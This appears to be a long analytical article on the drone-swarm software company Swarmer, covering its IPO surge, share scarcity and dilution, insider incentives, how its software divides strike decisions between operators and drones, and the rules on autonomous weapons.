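The company's own margin forecast supports his condition that the contracts must also grow. Management expected a gross margin above 70% as the business grew, though it has also given a figure of 80%. At 70%, the whole $16.3 million would leave about $11.4 million to pay for engineers, managers and offices. Swarmer's operating expenses in early 2026 were about $18 million a year, including the cost of the IPO. Even if every customer paid in full within a year, Swarmer would probably still have made a loss or come close to one.

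That week, Bloomberg Law instead treated the surge as a Wall Street fad. Like Steve Sosnick's remark about buzzwords, this explains why people bought the shares but adds little to the argument that the accounts did not support the price.

### The reply that investors were buying future sales

The best reply to the sceptics is that Swarmer's past revenue was the wrong thing to measure. The company calls revenue a trailing indicator, one that changes only after the business has, and attributes the lag to slow defence procurement and its dependence on a few customers. A manufacturer has to test the software, integrate it with a particular drone model and win an order from an army before it needs many licences. Sales in 2025 therefore reflected decisions customers had made much earlier, when Swarmer was a start-up with very little money.

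The commitments partly support this reply. Spread over two years, they would bring in about $8 million a year, or 26 times 2025 revenue. Swarmer would then need to grow less than fivefold to reach $38 million. Investors who trusted the contracts could reasonably ignore the old accounts, but those who shared DroneXL's doubts had almost nothing else to rely on. The disagreement is about how many of the contracts would turn into revenue, and how soon.

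But future sales do not explain why the price rose so much in one day. The commitments were already in the prospectus when investors paid $5 on Monday, a day before others paid $31.

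## The case that a shortage of shares drove the jump

Starting Tuesday, anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares, not only the investors Lucid had chosen. Alaric Securities' *SWMR* (2026) listed "a structural supply squeeze" first among the causes of the surge, ahead of enthusiasm for defence technology.

On this view, $31 was what the keenest buyers would pay for a small number of shares, so it would be poor evidence of what most investors thought Swarmer was worth.

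### How a small float raises the price

The economist Edward Miller explained how a shortage of shares can raise their price in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977). Investors disagree about what a company is worth, especially a new one with little history, and those who value the shares most outbid everyone else. When there are few shares, a small group of optimists can own them all, and the price settles at what the least optimistic member of that group will pay. Doubters who stay away do not lower the price, since they have no shares to sell.

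Suppose 10,000 investors would each like 1,000 shares of a new company, and their estimates of its value run evenly from nothing to $40 a share, with an average of $20. If only 3 million shares are available, the 3,000 most optimistic investors can buy them all, and the price settles near $28. If 9 million are available, the company needs 9,000 holders, and the price drops to about $4 even though no investor's estimate has changed.

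Founders and early backers would normally sell during a sharp rise, adding to the supply of shares. After an IPO most of them cannot, because the bank asks them to sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period. The usual period is 180 days. Counted from Swarmer's pricing on 16 March, it would have ended on 12 September.

Short sellers can also add supply by borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. If doubters in the example borrowed and sold 2 million shares on top of the first 3 million, the optimists would have to buy 5 million and the price would fall to $20. But insiders generally cannot lend locked-up stock, so short sellers have to borrow from the small group that owns the float, and many of those owners may hold their shares for only a few minutes.

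It is uncertain how much short selling this prevents. In *Short Selling in Initial Public Offerings* (2010), Amy Edwards and Kathleen Hanley found short selling on the first day of almost every IPO they studied. Those IPOs dated from 2005 and 2006, and most were much larger than Swarmer's. Skeptical investors could probably short some Swarmer stock on 17 March, though perhaps not enough to affect the price much with so many buyers.

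Harrison Hong, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong extended Miller's idea in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (2006). In their model, buyers will pay more than they think a share is worth if they have a good chance of selling it later to someone more optimistic. A small float strengthens this effect, so the model predicts a high price, heavy trading and large price swings, followed by a fall as lock-ups end. The prediction of heavy trading helps distinguish the model from Miller's simpler argument, which does not require optimists to trade once they own the shares.

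### Ten times the offering in two days

On Tuesday, the first day of trading, 12.3 million Swarmer shares traded, about 3.6 times the 3.45 million in the offering. Wednesday's volume was 6.4 times the offering. At those rates, the average share in the float changed hands about once every 110 minutes on Tuesday and once an hour on Wednesday.

Those averages include shares that barely traded. Some investors who received shares at $5 probably kept them, so the remaining shares must have changed hands more often than average. Trading firms also add to the volume when they buy from one customer and sell to another a second later.

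The volume on 17 March shows that owners would sell if the price was high enough, so the shortage was not due to owners refusing to sell. But each share sold needed a buyer willing to hold it at the new price. Because the float was only 3.45 million shares, a modest number of such buyers was enough. At an average of 500 shares each, 6,900 investors could have owned all of it.

### Other first days

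Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, keeps the best-known record of American IPOs. In his data, the average first-day gain since 1980 is about 19%, and even in 1999, at the height of the internet boom, it was about 71%. His main sample excludes shares offered at less than $5, a minimum Swarmer only just met. Swarmer's 520% gain is far larger than ordinary IPO discounts could explain.

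The closest comparison is Newsmax, whose first-day gain was even larger. Its viewers already knew the brand and wanted to own the stock, but it had sold only 7.5 million shares, about 6% of the company. On its third day on the New York Stock Exchange, the stock lost more than three-quarters of its value.

Small Nasdaq companies have also had extreme rises without a new offering. Shares of QMMM Holdings, a Hong Kong advertising company, rose by almost 1,000% in about three weeks in September 2025. The SEC suspended trading over suspected manipulation because unknown people had been recommending the stock on social media. A small float makes manipulation easier because it takes little money to move the price. Manipulation is not needed to explain Swarmer's debut, since a war and heavy news coverage were enough to attract buyers.

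Swarmer's shares jumped again after the debut, rising 35% in one day. Quiver Quantitative's *Swarmer (SWMR) jumps 35% as low-float post-IPO momentum continues* attributed the rise mainly to the limited float and momentum trading, since no single piece of news explained it. This is a reasonable guess, but the absence of news does not prove that the float caused the rise.

Despite these comparisons, a small float can explain only part of the jump. Many companies list on Nasdaq each year by selling a few million shares, and very few of them rise sixfold on the first day. Swarmer also needed an unusual number of eager buyers, who were probably attracted by the popularity of defence and AI stocks that week.

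### The smallest offering Nasdaq would accept

Nasdaq requires a loss-making company to have at least $15 million of shares in public hands when it lists. Since April 2025 it has counted only the shares a company sells in the offering. Swarmer's basic offering was 3 million shares at $5, which is exactly $15 million. If Lucid had set the price at $4, the bottom of the range, Swarmer would have had to sell 3.75 million shares to qualify.

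Before April 2025, shares that existing holders had registered for resale also counted toward the minimum. Nasdaq changed the rule after finding that listings that relied on such shares were more volatile on their first day. It later raised the minimum for profitable companies to the same $15 million, a change the SEC approved in December 2025. Around the same time, Nasdaq gained the power to reject a company whose shares it considers easy to manipulate, taking into account the expected float and the record of the company's advisers.

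The SEC is also trying to make listing easier. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, argued in December 2025 for lighter disclosure requirements for smaller and newer public companies. That might bring more companies like Swarmer to the market, while the new Nasdaq rules exclude some even smaller ones.

None of these rules would have prevented Swarmer's jump. Nasdaq measures its $15 million minimum at the offer price, before trading starts, but the first-day price depends on how many shares are available relative to demand. A minimum of $50 million would have required Swarmer to sell 10 million shares at $5, which would probably have made the rise smaller. It might also have kept Swarmer off Nasdaq, since the whole company was worth only about $62 million at that price.

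### The $90 million that Swarmer did not raise

At Tuesday's close, each of the 3.45 million shares was worth $26 more than Swarmer had sold it for. The total difference, which finance researchers call "money left on the table", was about $90 million, more than five times the $17.25 million that Swarmer raised.

A higher price would also have diluted earlier shareholders less. If Swarmer had raised the same sum by selling fewer shares at $31, they would have kept about 94% of the shares outstanding instead of 72%. But Nasdaq would not have allowed such a small offering, because a new listing needs at least 1 million publicly held shares.

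The $90 million is probably an overestimate. Many of Tuesday's buyers may have bid because they saw the price rising, which they would not have seen if Swarmer had sold its shares at $31 on Monday. But even if it had sold them at $12.50, the price of the first trade, Swarmer would have raised about $26 million more than it did.

Most of economists' explanations for why companies sell shares too cheaply do not involve a small float. Kevin Rock's *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (1986) starts from the fact that some investors know more than others. Suppose two IPOs are priced at $5 a share, but one is worth $6 and the other $4. An uninformed investor orders 100 shares of each. Informed investors buy up the good one, so the uninformed investor gets only 20 of those shares but all 100 of the bad ones, and loses $80 overall. To keep such investors buying, companies have to price IPOs below their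 value on average. This explains discounts of 10% or 20% well, but a company would hardly need to sell its shares for a sixth of their value to keep uninformed investors interested.

Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt, in *How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues* (1989), focused on banks' talks with large investors before pricing. An investor who admits strong interest drives up the offer price, so the bank has to reward that honesty with cheap shares. It therefore raises the offer price only part of the way when demand is strong. Ritter's data fit this theory, because IPOs priced above their range have gained about 50% on the first day, and those priced within it only a little over 10%. On this theory, Lucid's midpoint price suggests that the investors it asked were not exceptionally keen, and that the buyers who drove up the price on Tuesday were mostly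 other people.

The bank, Lucid, may also have favored a low price to limit its own risk. According to Swarmer's prospectus, Lucid had agreed to buy the whole offering and resell it, so it would have had to keep any shares that investors did not want. A low price made unsold shares less likely. It also reduced the risk of lawsuits, because investors who make money on an IPO have little reason to sue over its prospectus.

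Another possibility is that banks use cheap shares to reward favoured clients, who may repay them with other business. Tim Loughran and Ritter discussed this in *Why Has IPO Underpricing Changed Over Time?* (2004), and also argued that companies accept low prices in return for coverage by the bank's analysts. However, the low price reduced Lucid's own commission, which would have been about $1 million higher if it could have sold all the shares at $10. Companies do not have to publish who received their IPO shares, so it is hard to tell whether Lucid's clients benefited in this way.

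Swarmer's pre-IPO shareholders may not have minded leaving money on the table. Their roughly 8.9 million shares were worth $231 million more at $31 than at the offer price. Loughran and Ritter suggested in 2002 that founders learn about the money they left on the table on the same day they learn they are rich, so they rarely complain about it.

### Counting the shares

The $380 million value in the headlines is based only on the roughly 12.3 million shares outstanding after the IPO. The company's June 2026 prospectus lists options, warrants and stock awards that would bring the total to about 28.5 million shares.

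At $31 each, 28.5 million shares are worth about $884 million. Holders of options and warrants would have to pay Swarmer roughly $24 million to turn them into shares, which reduces the value to about $860 million. The payments are small because many of the options and warrants have very low exercise prices, averaging about $1.50 across all the extra shares.

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $31 | IPO shares as a part of the total |
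|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the IPO | 12.3 million | $380 million | 28% |
| Renaissance Capital's fully diluted count | 23.4 million | $725 million | 15% |
| June 2026 prospectus, all rights included | 28.5 million | $860 million, after exercise payments | 12% |

The largest count dates from almost three months after the debut and may include awards that did not exist in March, so Renaissance Capital's figure is better for the first day. Even by that figure, a buyer who looked only at the $380 million headline would have underestimated the price of the whole company by nearly half.

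On the second day of trading, Sri (2026) warned in *Swarmer Stock Jumps Nearly 1,000% Since Debut* of dilution from the growing pool of employee stock. Much of that dilution has since happened. In August, one insider converted 3,997,762 options or similar rights into shares, according to insider filings for Swarmer. In September, a holder exchanged 899,988 warrants with an exercise price of $3.33 for 819,487 shares. The holder apparently gave up the other 80,501 shares to cover the $3 million cost, so Swarmer received no cash. By October, Swarmer had 15.61 million shares outstanding, according to *Swarmer Inc (SWMR)*, more than a quarter above the March figure.

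Swarmer may soon issue more shares. Under its agreement to buy the Ukrainian ground-robot maker Ratel Robotics, announced in September, it would issue 1,064,942 new shares at closing and up to 4,422,125 more if Ratel meets targets for 2026 to 2028, according to secwatch.observer's *Swarmer to acquire Ratel Robotics for up to $224M* (2026). The new shares still needed shareholder approval when the companies signed the agreement.

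The deal also shows how useful a high share price is to the company. Only $14.4 million of the $224 million maximum is cash. The rest is Swarmer stock, which the agreement values at about $38 a share. At $5 a share, Swarmer would have had to offer almost 42 million shares to reach the same total, more than three times as many as existed after the IPO. By October the stock had fallen to about $10, a price at which the maximum payment is worth about $69 million, less than a third of the original $224 million.

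### Erik Prince's options

Erik Prince, a former US Navy SEAL, founded the private military company Blackwater in 1997. Its guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square in 2007, and Prince sold the company in 2010. He is Swarmer's non-executive chairman, so he does not run its daily business, but he has become its best-known representative.

Prince holds options on 1.77 million shares at $3.33 each. If all of them had vested, meaning he could use them, they would have been worth about $3 million at the offer price and $49 million at $31. Part of the award vests only if Swarmer's market value reaches $500 million. With 12.3 million shares, that means a share price of around $40.50, slightly above the first day's high and well below the second day's close. Such conditions often require the value to hold for some time, so one day above the threshold may not be enough.

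One weakness of a target for market value rather than share price is that every new share counts towards it, including shares Swarmer issues for an acquisition. With 15.61 million shares outstanding, the company would reach $500 million at about $32 a share. If it also issued every share in the Ratel deal, it would need only $23.70 a share. Prince would then have met the target even though ordinary shareholders who bought at $31 would be losing money.

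Prince, who chairs Swarmer, is also chief executive of one of its possible customers, Vectus Air Defense Systems, a new company in which Swarmer owns 20%. In September 2026 the two companies signed a non-binding agreement under which Vectus intends to buy at least 40 air defence systems from Swarmer in the first year of production and 80 or more in the second. News of such orders could raise the market value on which some of Prince's options depend. Shareholders therefore have good reason to look closely at the agreement, although this is not evidence that the terms are unfair.

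Other insiders had even more to gain. The one who converted rights in August held 5,339,602 shares afterwards, worth about $230 million at Swarmer's 13 August closing price of $42.99. The filings do not show that this insider sold any, and gains remain on paper when owners cannot or do not sell.

### Lucid's three roles

Lucid Capital Markets sold the shares in Swarmer's IPO. Four weeks later, its analyst Alex Fuhrman began covering the stock with a "Buy" rating and a $60 price target. Google listed no other analyst with a rating on the stock. In June, Lucid agreed to buy up to 3 million new shares from Swarmer over time at 98% of the average market price.

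The rating is weak evidence that the shares were worth $60. Banks usually wait 25 days after an IPO before their analysts write about the company, and Fuhrman started on the first working day after that. Daniel Bradley, Bradford Jordan and Ritter found in *The Quiet Period Goes Out with a Bang* (2003) that analysts began covering about three-quarters of newly listed companies as soon as the wait ended, almost always with a favourable rating. American rules separate a bank's analysts from its deal-makers, and Fuhrman may well have believed in the target. But investors had no independent forecast to compare it with.

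Under the June agreement, Lucid pays 2% less than the average market price and can resell the shares to the public. At $40 a share the discount is 80 cents, and at $10 it is 20 cents, so Lucid earns more per share when the price is high. Lucid can still lose money if the stock falls before it resells the shares.

Benzinga's *Swarmer Stock Stumbles After The Close* reported that Swarmer's stock fell in after-hours trading when the company registered the 3 million shares for resale. The fall fits the view that scarcity was supporting the price, because the agreement could add almost as many shares to the market as the IPO had, but it fits equally well with investors disliking dilution.

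Swarmer had raised $26.8 million from the agreement by 10 August, including $8.8 million before the end of June, according to Quartr. If Lucid paid between $40 and $60 a share, it bought roughly 450,000 to 670,000 shares. At those prices, Swarmer raised more than one and a half times as much as in the IPO by selling less than a fifth as many shares. This recovered some of the money it had missed out on in March by selling shares for less than investors would have paid, at the expense of those who bought the new shares before the price fell.

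### Whether scarcity could last for months

A shortage of shares cannot fully explain even the first day's trading. The float was the same when the stock traded at $11.25 as when it reached $40 a few hours later. Demand must have risen in between, as more people heard about the stock or saw that it was climbing. The small float then made the price rise much more than it would have in a larger offering.

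If the shortage had come only from first-day orders, the price should have collapsed within days, as Newsmax's did. But Swarmer's lowest close in its first nine weeks was $26.36, and the shares were at $38.86 on 22 May, according to MarketBeat's *Swarmer (SWMR) Stock Price, News & Analysis*. Sceptics of the shortage explanation can reasonably argue that investors had plenty of time by then to read the accounts and change their minds.

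Miller's argument can account for this, because it depends on how long the supply stays limited. If most insiders could not sell before September, a few thousand determined optimists could have supported the price all summer, regardless of what everyone else had read. The shares that Lucid bought by 10 August added only 13% to 19% to the original float, so it is not surprising that the price held up.

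The price then fell at about the time the explanation predicts. On 17 September, five days after a 180-day lock-up would have ended, insider filings showed that one holder had transferred 1,124,981 shares for no payment, as a fund does when it distributes shares to its own investors. This equalled a third of the shares sold in the IPO, and the recipients may have been free to sell. Filings that day also showed a sale of 23,885 shares at $24.12. Short sellers had found shares to borrow too. The stock-data site Equibles showed short interest of 6.3%, which works out to nearly 1 million shares, when the company was worth about $157 million.

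But the stock had already lost more than 40% between 13 August and that sale at $24.12. Investors may have sold early because they expected the lock-up to end, but they also had other reasons to sell. Swarmer had published its second-quarter results on 13 August and announced the Ratel deal on 10 September. *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001), by Laura Field and Gordon Hanka, found an average fall of only about 1.5% in the three days around the end of a lock-up. Swarmer's drop from $43 to $10 is so much larger that new shares alone are unlikely to have caused it, and some of the optimists must have changed their minds about the company.

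## How the software works and who decides to strike

The favourable explanation of Swarmer's share price assumes that its software does most of a pilot's work. A swarm that needs less human control is worth more to an army. But it also raises harder questions about who decides to kill, and governments may restrict what it can do.

### The three layers

Swarmer OS encrypts messages, carries video, and joins the drones in a mesh network, in which each drone can pass on messages for the others. If a hill blocks the radio path between the operator and one bomber, another drone that both can reach relays the order.

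Swarmer AI plans a path for each drone, assigns drones to targets and recognises objects in the camera's view. It needs current information from the drones, such as their positions, battery levels and remaining bombs, and it sends each drone its next task. People use Swarmer UI to plan the mission, define targets and authorise the use of force. In March 2026, Kyiv Post found earlier names on the company's website: MINAS for the software that lets drones work together, and STYX for the command system.

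If a bomber's battery runs low on the way to a target, Swarmer OS reports the battery level, Swarmer AI gives the target to another bomber, and the operator sees the new plan on the screen. Without Swarmer AI, two pilots would have to notice the problem and agree on what to do.

Drones that carry only Swarmer OS, including most of those in the Meta Bureau order, still need pilots, so they do not yet raise the question of what a swarm may decide for itself.

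### From the search area to the strike

*Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article based on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a Ukrainian unit's typical mission, which involves one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. Each bomber may carry up to 25 small bombs. The crew consists of a planner, a navigator and an operator.

The operator first sets a zone in which the swarm will look for enemy positions. The drones navigate independently and keep their distance from one another so that they do not form one large target. They cannot evade fire. The reconnaissance drone sends back video, and the operator orders a strike on a target marked in it. It is unclear whether a crew member or the recognition software adds the mark. This matters because people may check a target suggested to them less carefully than one they found themselves.

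After the order, the drones calculate when each bomber will attack, based on its distance to the target, battery power and remaining bombs. Suppose one bomber is a kilometre from an artillery gun with three bombs left, and the other is three kilometres away with twenty. The software might send the nearer one first and keep the other for whatever survives. The bombers keep attacking until they detect that they have destroyed the target, although the operator can abort the mission.

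| Choice | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where to search | Operator | Civilians are in the zone |
| What to attack | Operator, from the video | The target is not what it seems |
| Which bomber goes first | Drones | The swarm wastes battery power or bombs |
| When each bomber attacks | Drones | Someone has walked up to the target since the order |
| Whether to attack again | Drones | Bombs fall on wounded survivors |
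| Whether to abort | Operator | The order arrives too late |

The drones decide among themselves which one attacks first, but this makes little difference to anyone on the ground if a person has approved the target and the bombers are similar. The choices of when to attack and whether to attack again are more serious, because the situation at the target can change after the operator's order.

Swarmer says its system has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must authorise lethal force. Kyiv Post went further and wrote that the software needs people to make "all life-or-death decisions". The reported mission supports this for the choice of target, but only partly for what follows. A Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times told the Wall Street Journal, "You set the target and they do the rest." With two full bombers, one order could release up to 50 bombs.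 The laws of war protect soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight, so deciding to bomb the same place again can also be a life-or-death decision.

The mission also weakens the claim that swarms reduce the need for pilots, because three people ran three drones, the same ratio as one pilot per drone. An ordinary bomber crew often includes more than a pilot, so the swarm may still have needed fewer people than usual. But most of the saving would come only if the same three people directed a much larger group.

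### What happens under jamming

A pilot who steers a drone by hand needs a continuous radio link to receive video and send commands. A jammer blocks these signals with noise, and losing them for even a few seconds can cause a crash. Swarmer's drones steer themselves, so they need far fewer commands. The Wall Street Journal described missions in which the operator could transmit to the swarm only once a minute, to reduce the enemy's chances of interfering.

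If abort orders follow the same schedule, the limit also makes it harder to stop an attack. Suppose a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The operator would wait 30 seconds on average for the next transmission, and a minute at worst. A bomber flying at 15 metres a second covers 450 metres in 30 seconds and 900 in a minute, so the operator could see the car before the strike and still be unable to prevent it.

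The mesh network helps when jamming affects only some of the drones, because the others can relay messages around the gap, but it helps much less when a jammer covers the whole group. If the operator loses the video before ordering a strike, the operator has nothing to approve, and the mission should stop. Jamming after the order is harder to deal with, because the drones already have a target and the operator can no longer call them back.

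Swarmer advertises its coordination software for "denied environments", places where jamming blocks radio links or satellite navigation. Public accounts don't describe what the drones do there if they lose contact with the operator completely. They might fly home, wait in the air for the link to return, or finish the attack. Swarmer's claim of a human in the loop would be consistent with finishing an attack that a person had already ordered, but not with choosing a new target. The Pentagon made the same distinction in 2012, in its first policy on autonomous weapons. If armed drones it classed as semi-autonomous lost communications, the policy required them to attack only targets that an operator had already selected.

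### Whether narrow AI prevents mistakes

Swarmer argues that its design limits errors because it uses AI modules, each built for one task, inside fixed rules. A recognition module might have only four possible answers, such as tank, truck, gun or nothing, whereas a chatbot can produce almost any sentence, including a false one nobody anticipated. A fixed rule can block an action regardless of the module's answer, for example by forbidding a drone to release a bomb without an order.

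A module with four possible answers cannot give a fifth, and it is easier to test than a chatbot because engineers can show it thousands of images and count its mistakes. But it can still misidentify a tractor as a tank, an ordinary error that can kill the wrong people.

How often a module makes that error depends heavily on where an army uses it. Suppose it recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. In an area with 10 military and 200 civilian vehicles, it would mark nine or ten military vehicles and four civilian ones, so about 30% of its marks would be wrong. With only five civilian vehicles, about 1% would be wrong. The same software could therefore perform very well along an empty front line and badly in a town, so an accuracy figure from one would be misleading in the other.

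Fixed rules have a similar weakness because they depend on the information the drones receive. A rule against bombing outside the zone can fail if jamming causes a drone to miscalculate its position.

The best protection against a wrong target is therefore the operator watching the video, not the AI's narrow design. That protection is weakest after the first bomb, when the software itself judges whether the target is destroyed. If it wrongly judged that the target had survived, it would send more bombs unless the operator noticed and aborted in time.

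### Whether this is an autonomous weapon

There is no agreed answer, partly because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives one of the clearest definitions: weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. A sensor triggers the strike when something matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. This definition includes mines, even though they contain no AI, but excludes drones that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen.

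The reported Swarmer mission probably falls outside the definition, because the operator picks the target after seeing it. It would fall inside if the operator authorised the drones to attack anything they recognised as an enemy vehicle in the zone. The software already searches an area, recognises objects and carries out attacks, so the operator's approval is the main difference between the two cases. An army short of people or facing heavier jamming would be tempted to drop that approval. A commentary in Asia Times warned that recent events in Ukraine had increased concern about such a slide towards full autonomy.

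The ICRC also objects to delegating the timing of strikes. The laws of war require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, and the ICRC argues that people have to make these judgments in the circumstances of each attack. If a commander does not know exactly what a weapon will strike, or when and where, he has to decide in advance that every strike it might make would be lawful. That is feasible for a weapon active for two minutes over an empty field, but too much can change over several hours in a village.

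Armed forces mostly observe such limits already. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars or warships, away from civilians and with a person able to intervene. The ICRC lists swarms among the developments that could weaken these limits. Swarmer's users have gone beyond the usual targets. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that they have attacked soldiers and infrastructure as well as equipment, although an operator chose the target.

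Critics worry most about attacks on people. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned in a joint appeal that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target humans autonomously (Al-Monitor, 2026). A tank remains a military target for much longer than a soldier, who can surrender or collapse from a wound within seconds. Software trained to recognise soldiers may not recognise either event.

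### The defence of delegated timing

Armies have long used weapons that control the last part of an attack. Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, describes an American category of weapons, including some guided missiles, that use autonomous functions to hit targets a person has identified. After launch, nobody chooses the moment of such a missile's impact. Few people would say that the missile decided to kill, because a person chose the target and accepted that the strike would follow. On this view, a swarm that times an approved attack does much the same thing.

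A practical argument for letting software time the strikes is that if a person had to approve the exact moment of every bomb, the drones would need a continuous link, which Russian forces could jam. Kyiv Post's account of the company's case adds that computers can respond to changes in a split second. Software may also coordinate two approaching bombers better than two pilots talking over a radio, which could reduce collisions and wasted bombs.

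The comparison with missiles is convincing for the first strike if it comes soon after the order, but much less so for later strikes. A missile hits once, usually within minutes, whereas a swarm can wait, assess the damage and return. An operator who approved one attack on a gun may not have considered who might be trying to rescue its crew ten minutes later.

Swarmer could answer much of this criticism by making orders expire after a short time, or by asking the operator to approve each return to the target. Either change would need more communication and more of the operator's attention, which would reduce the advantage that makes the swarm worth buying.

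### The American rules

The U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive last rewritten in January 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department also requires that weapons be shown to be reliable under realistic conditions and that the people who use them follow the laws of war.

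An American government paper from 2018, cited by the Congressional Research Service, describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term" because the right amount of judgment differs from one weapon to another. The Pentagon can therefore accept delegated timing for one system and reject it for another. It also means that a company cannot prove compliance just by showing that the operator has to press a button.

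The directive binds American forces, not Ukraine's, so it matters to Swarmer mainly when selling to the Pentagon. A swarm whose operator identifies every target would probably count as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review that the 2023 text requires for most autonomous weapons. A version that picked its own targets would usually need that review, which could delay a sale. Swarmer therefore has both a commercial and an ethical reason to keep a person in charge of targets.

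On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The deadline fell on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

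Congress could write some of the existing policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, repeats the requirement for appropriate human judgment and adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the bill does not explain what that judgment would involve. The bill would make the requirement harder for a president to remove, but it would not settle whether a machine may choose when to strike.

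The Pentagon is preparing to use more of these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for working out the details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A dedicated command could strengthen the case for spending more of the defence budget on autonomous systems, which would help both Swarmer and its larger American rivals.

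### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. Countries have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026.

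The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that it gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Countries will then decide whether the text should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one.

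Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that countries had not agreed to a clear, immediate mandate to negotiate. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Thöni's description is fair for a body that needs Russian and American consent, but a text that countries may decide to keep voluntary puts little pressure on arms makers.

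The experts' existing draft calls for human judgement and control, predictable and reliable weapons, and a ban on using weapons whose effects a user cannot anticipate and limit. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of a person. The other would allow other autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus carrying soldiers would be off limits, because it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes.

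If countries adopted both additions, Swarmer could still sell the system as used in the reported mission, as long as it stayed outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. A version that hunted soldiers without an operator's approval would be illegal in the countries that joined, and one that attacked tanks would be easier to defend. The additions are unlikely to affect Swarmer's sales soon, because the experts have until the end of 2028 and countries would then still have to adopt and ratify a binding text.

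## What the 100,000 combat missions show

Prince and Fink both cited more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine as proof to investors that Swarmer's software works. How strong that proof is depends on what Swarmer counted as a mission.

### One number, several descriptions

In his letter at the front of the Swarmer prospectus, Prince counted the missions from April 2024 and called them "real-world missions in active combat environments". Swarmer worded its longer business description, which Renaissance Capital reproduced, more carefully. In it, the company dates its combat deployment to 2023 and attributes the missions to drones "equipped with" Trident OS, "operating at varying degrees of autonomy" depending on what each user wanted. Mintz, the company's law firm, shortened this to drones "powered by Swarmer's AI".

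The conflicting dates are probably the less serious problem. Fink told analysts that the first combat mission took place in April 2024, so the 2023 date may refer to earlier trials with military units. The start date affects the average number of missions per month but not the total.

The description of the drones matters more. Trident OS is the earlier name for Swarmer OS, which handles communications. According to MarketBeat's *Swarmer Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Fink said that Swarmer OS "does not include any autonomy". A mission could therefore count toward the total even if a pilot steered the drone by hand throughout and used the software only to encrypt the video. Swarmer may have divided its products differently in 2024, and "varying degrees of autonomy" implies that some missions used much more than encryption. But Mintz's wording goes further than the prospectus, because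 a drone with only the operating system has no AI from Swarmer.

The reported total has also stopped changing. Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) in September that soldiers had conducted more than 70,000 operations with the software, and Euromaidan Press reported more than 82,000 missions in October, an average of about 146 a day since April 2024. At that pace, the total would have passed 130,000 by the end of September 2026, when Fink and Westlake (2026) still wrote in *NATO Drones* that the software had "supported more than 100,000 combat missions".

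Swarmer may not have updated a round number that remains true. But use of the software may also have slowed, because the company's largest customer had stopped ordering and a licence ends when Russian forces shoot down the bomber using it.

### Missions that were not swarms

On the May 2026 call, Michael Latimore of Northland Capital Markets asked how many drones took part in each mission and whether the missions were strikes or surveillance. Fink replied that he could disclose only what the company was authorised to. He said the missions began with several drones doing reconnaissance or laying mines, and moved on to bombing. Groups grew from three drones to between eight and ten.

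In many of the early missions, the software flew the drones to the target area, a pilot took over to fire, and the software flew them home. Later missions worked like the reported attacks with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, and Fink said the operator marked the target on the screen. He said this later type was the main one by May 2026, but did not say how many of the 100,000 missions it accounted for.

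An autopilot can ease the pilot shortage even on missions in which a pilot fires. If a bomber drone flies itself for 20 minutes each way and spends four minutes over the target, the pilot steers for four minutes instead of 44, and could in theory serve eleven drones that arrive one after another. These drones would not be a swarm, because they would not need to exchange information or divide up targets. A good autopilot is useful, but easier for a rival to copy than swarming software.

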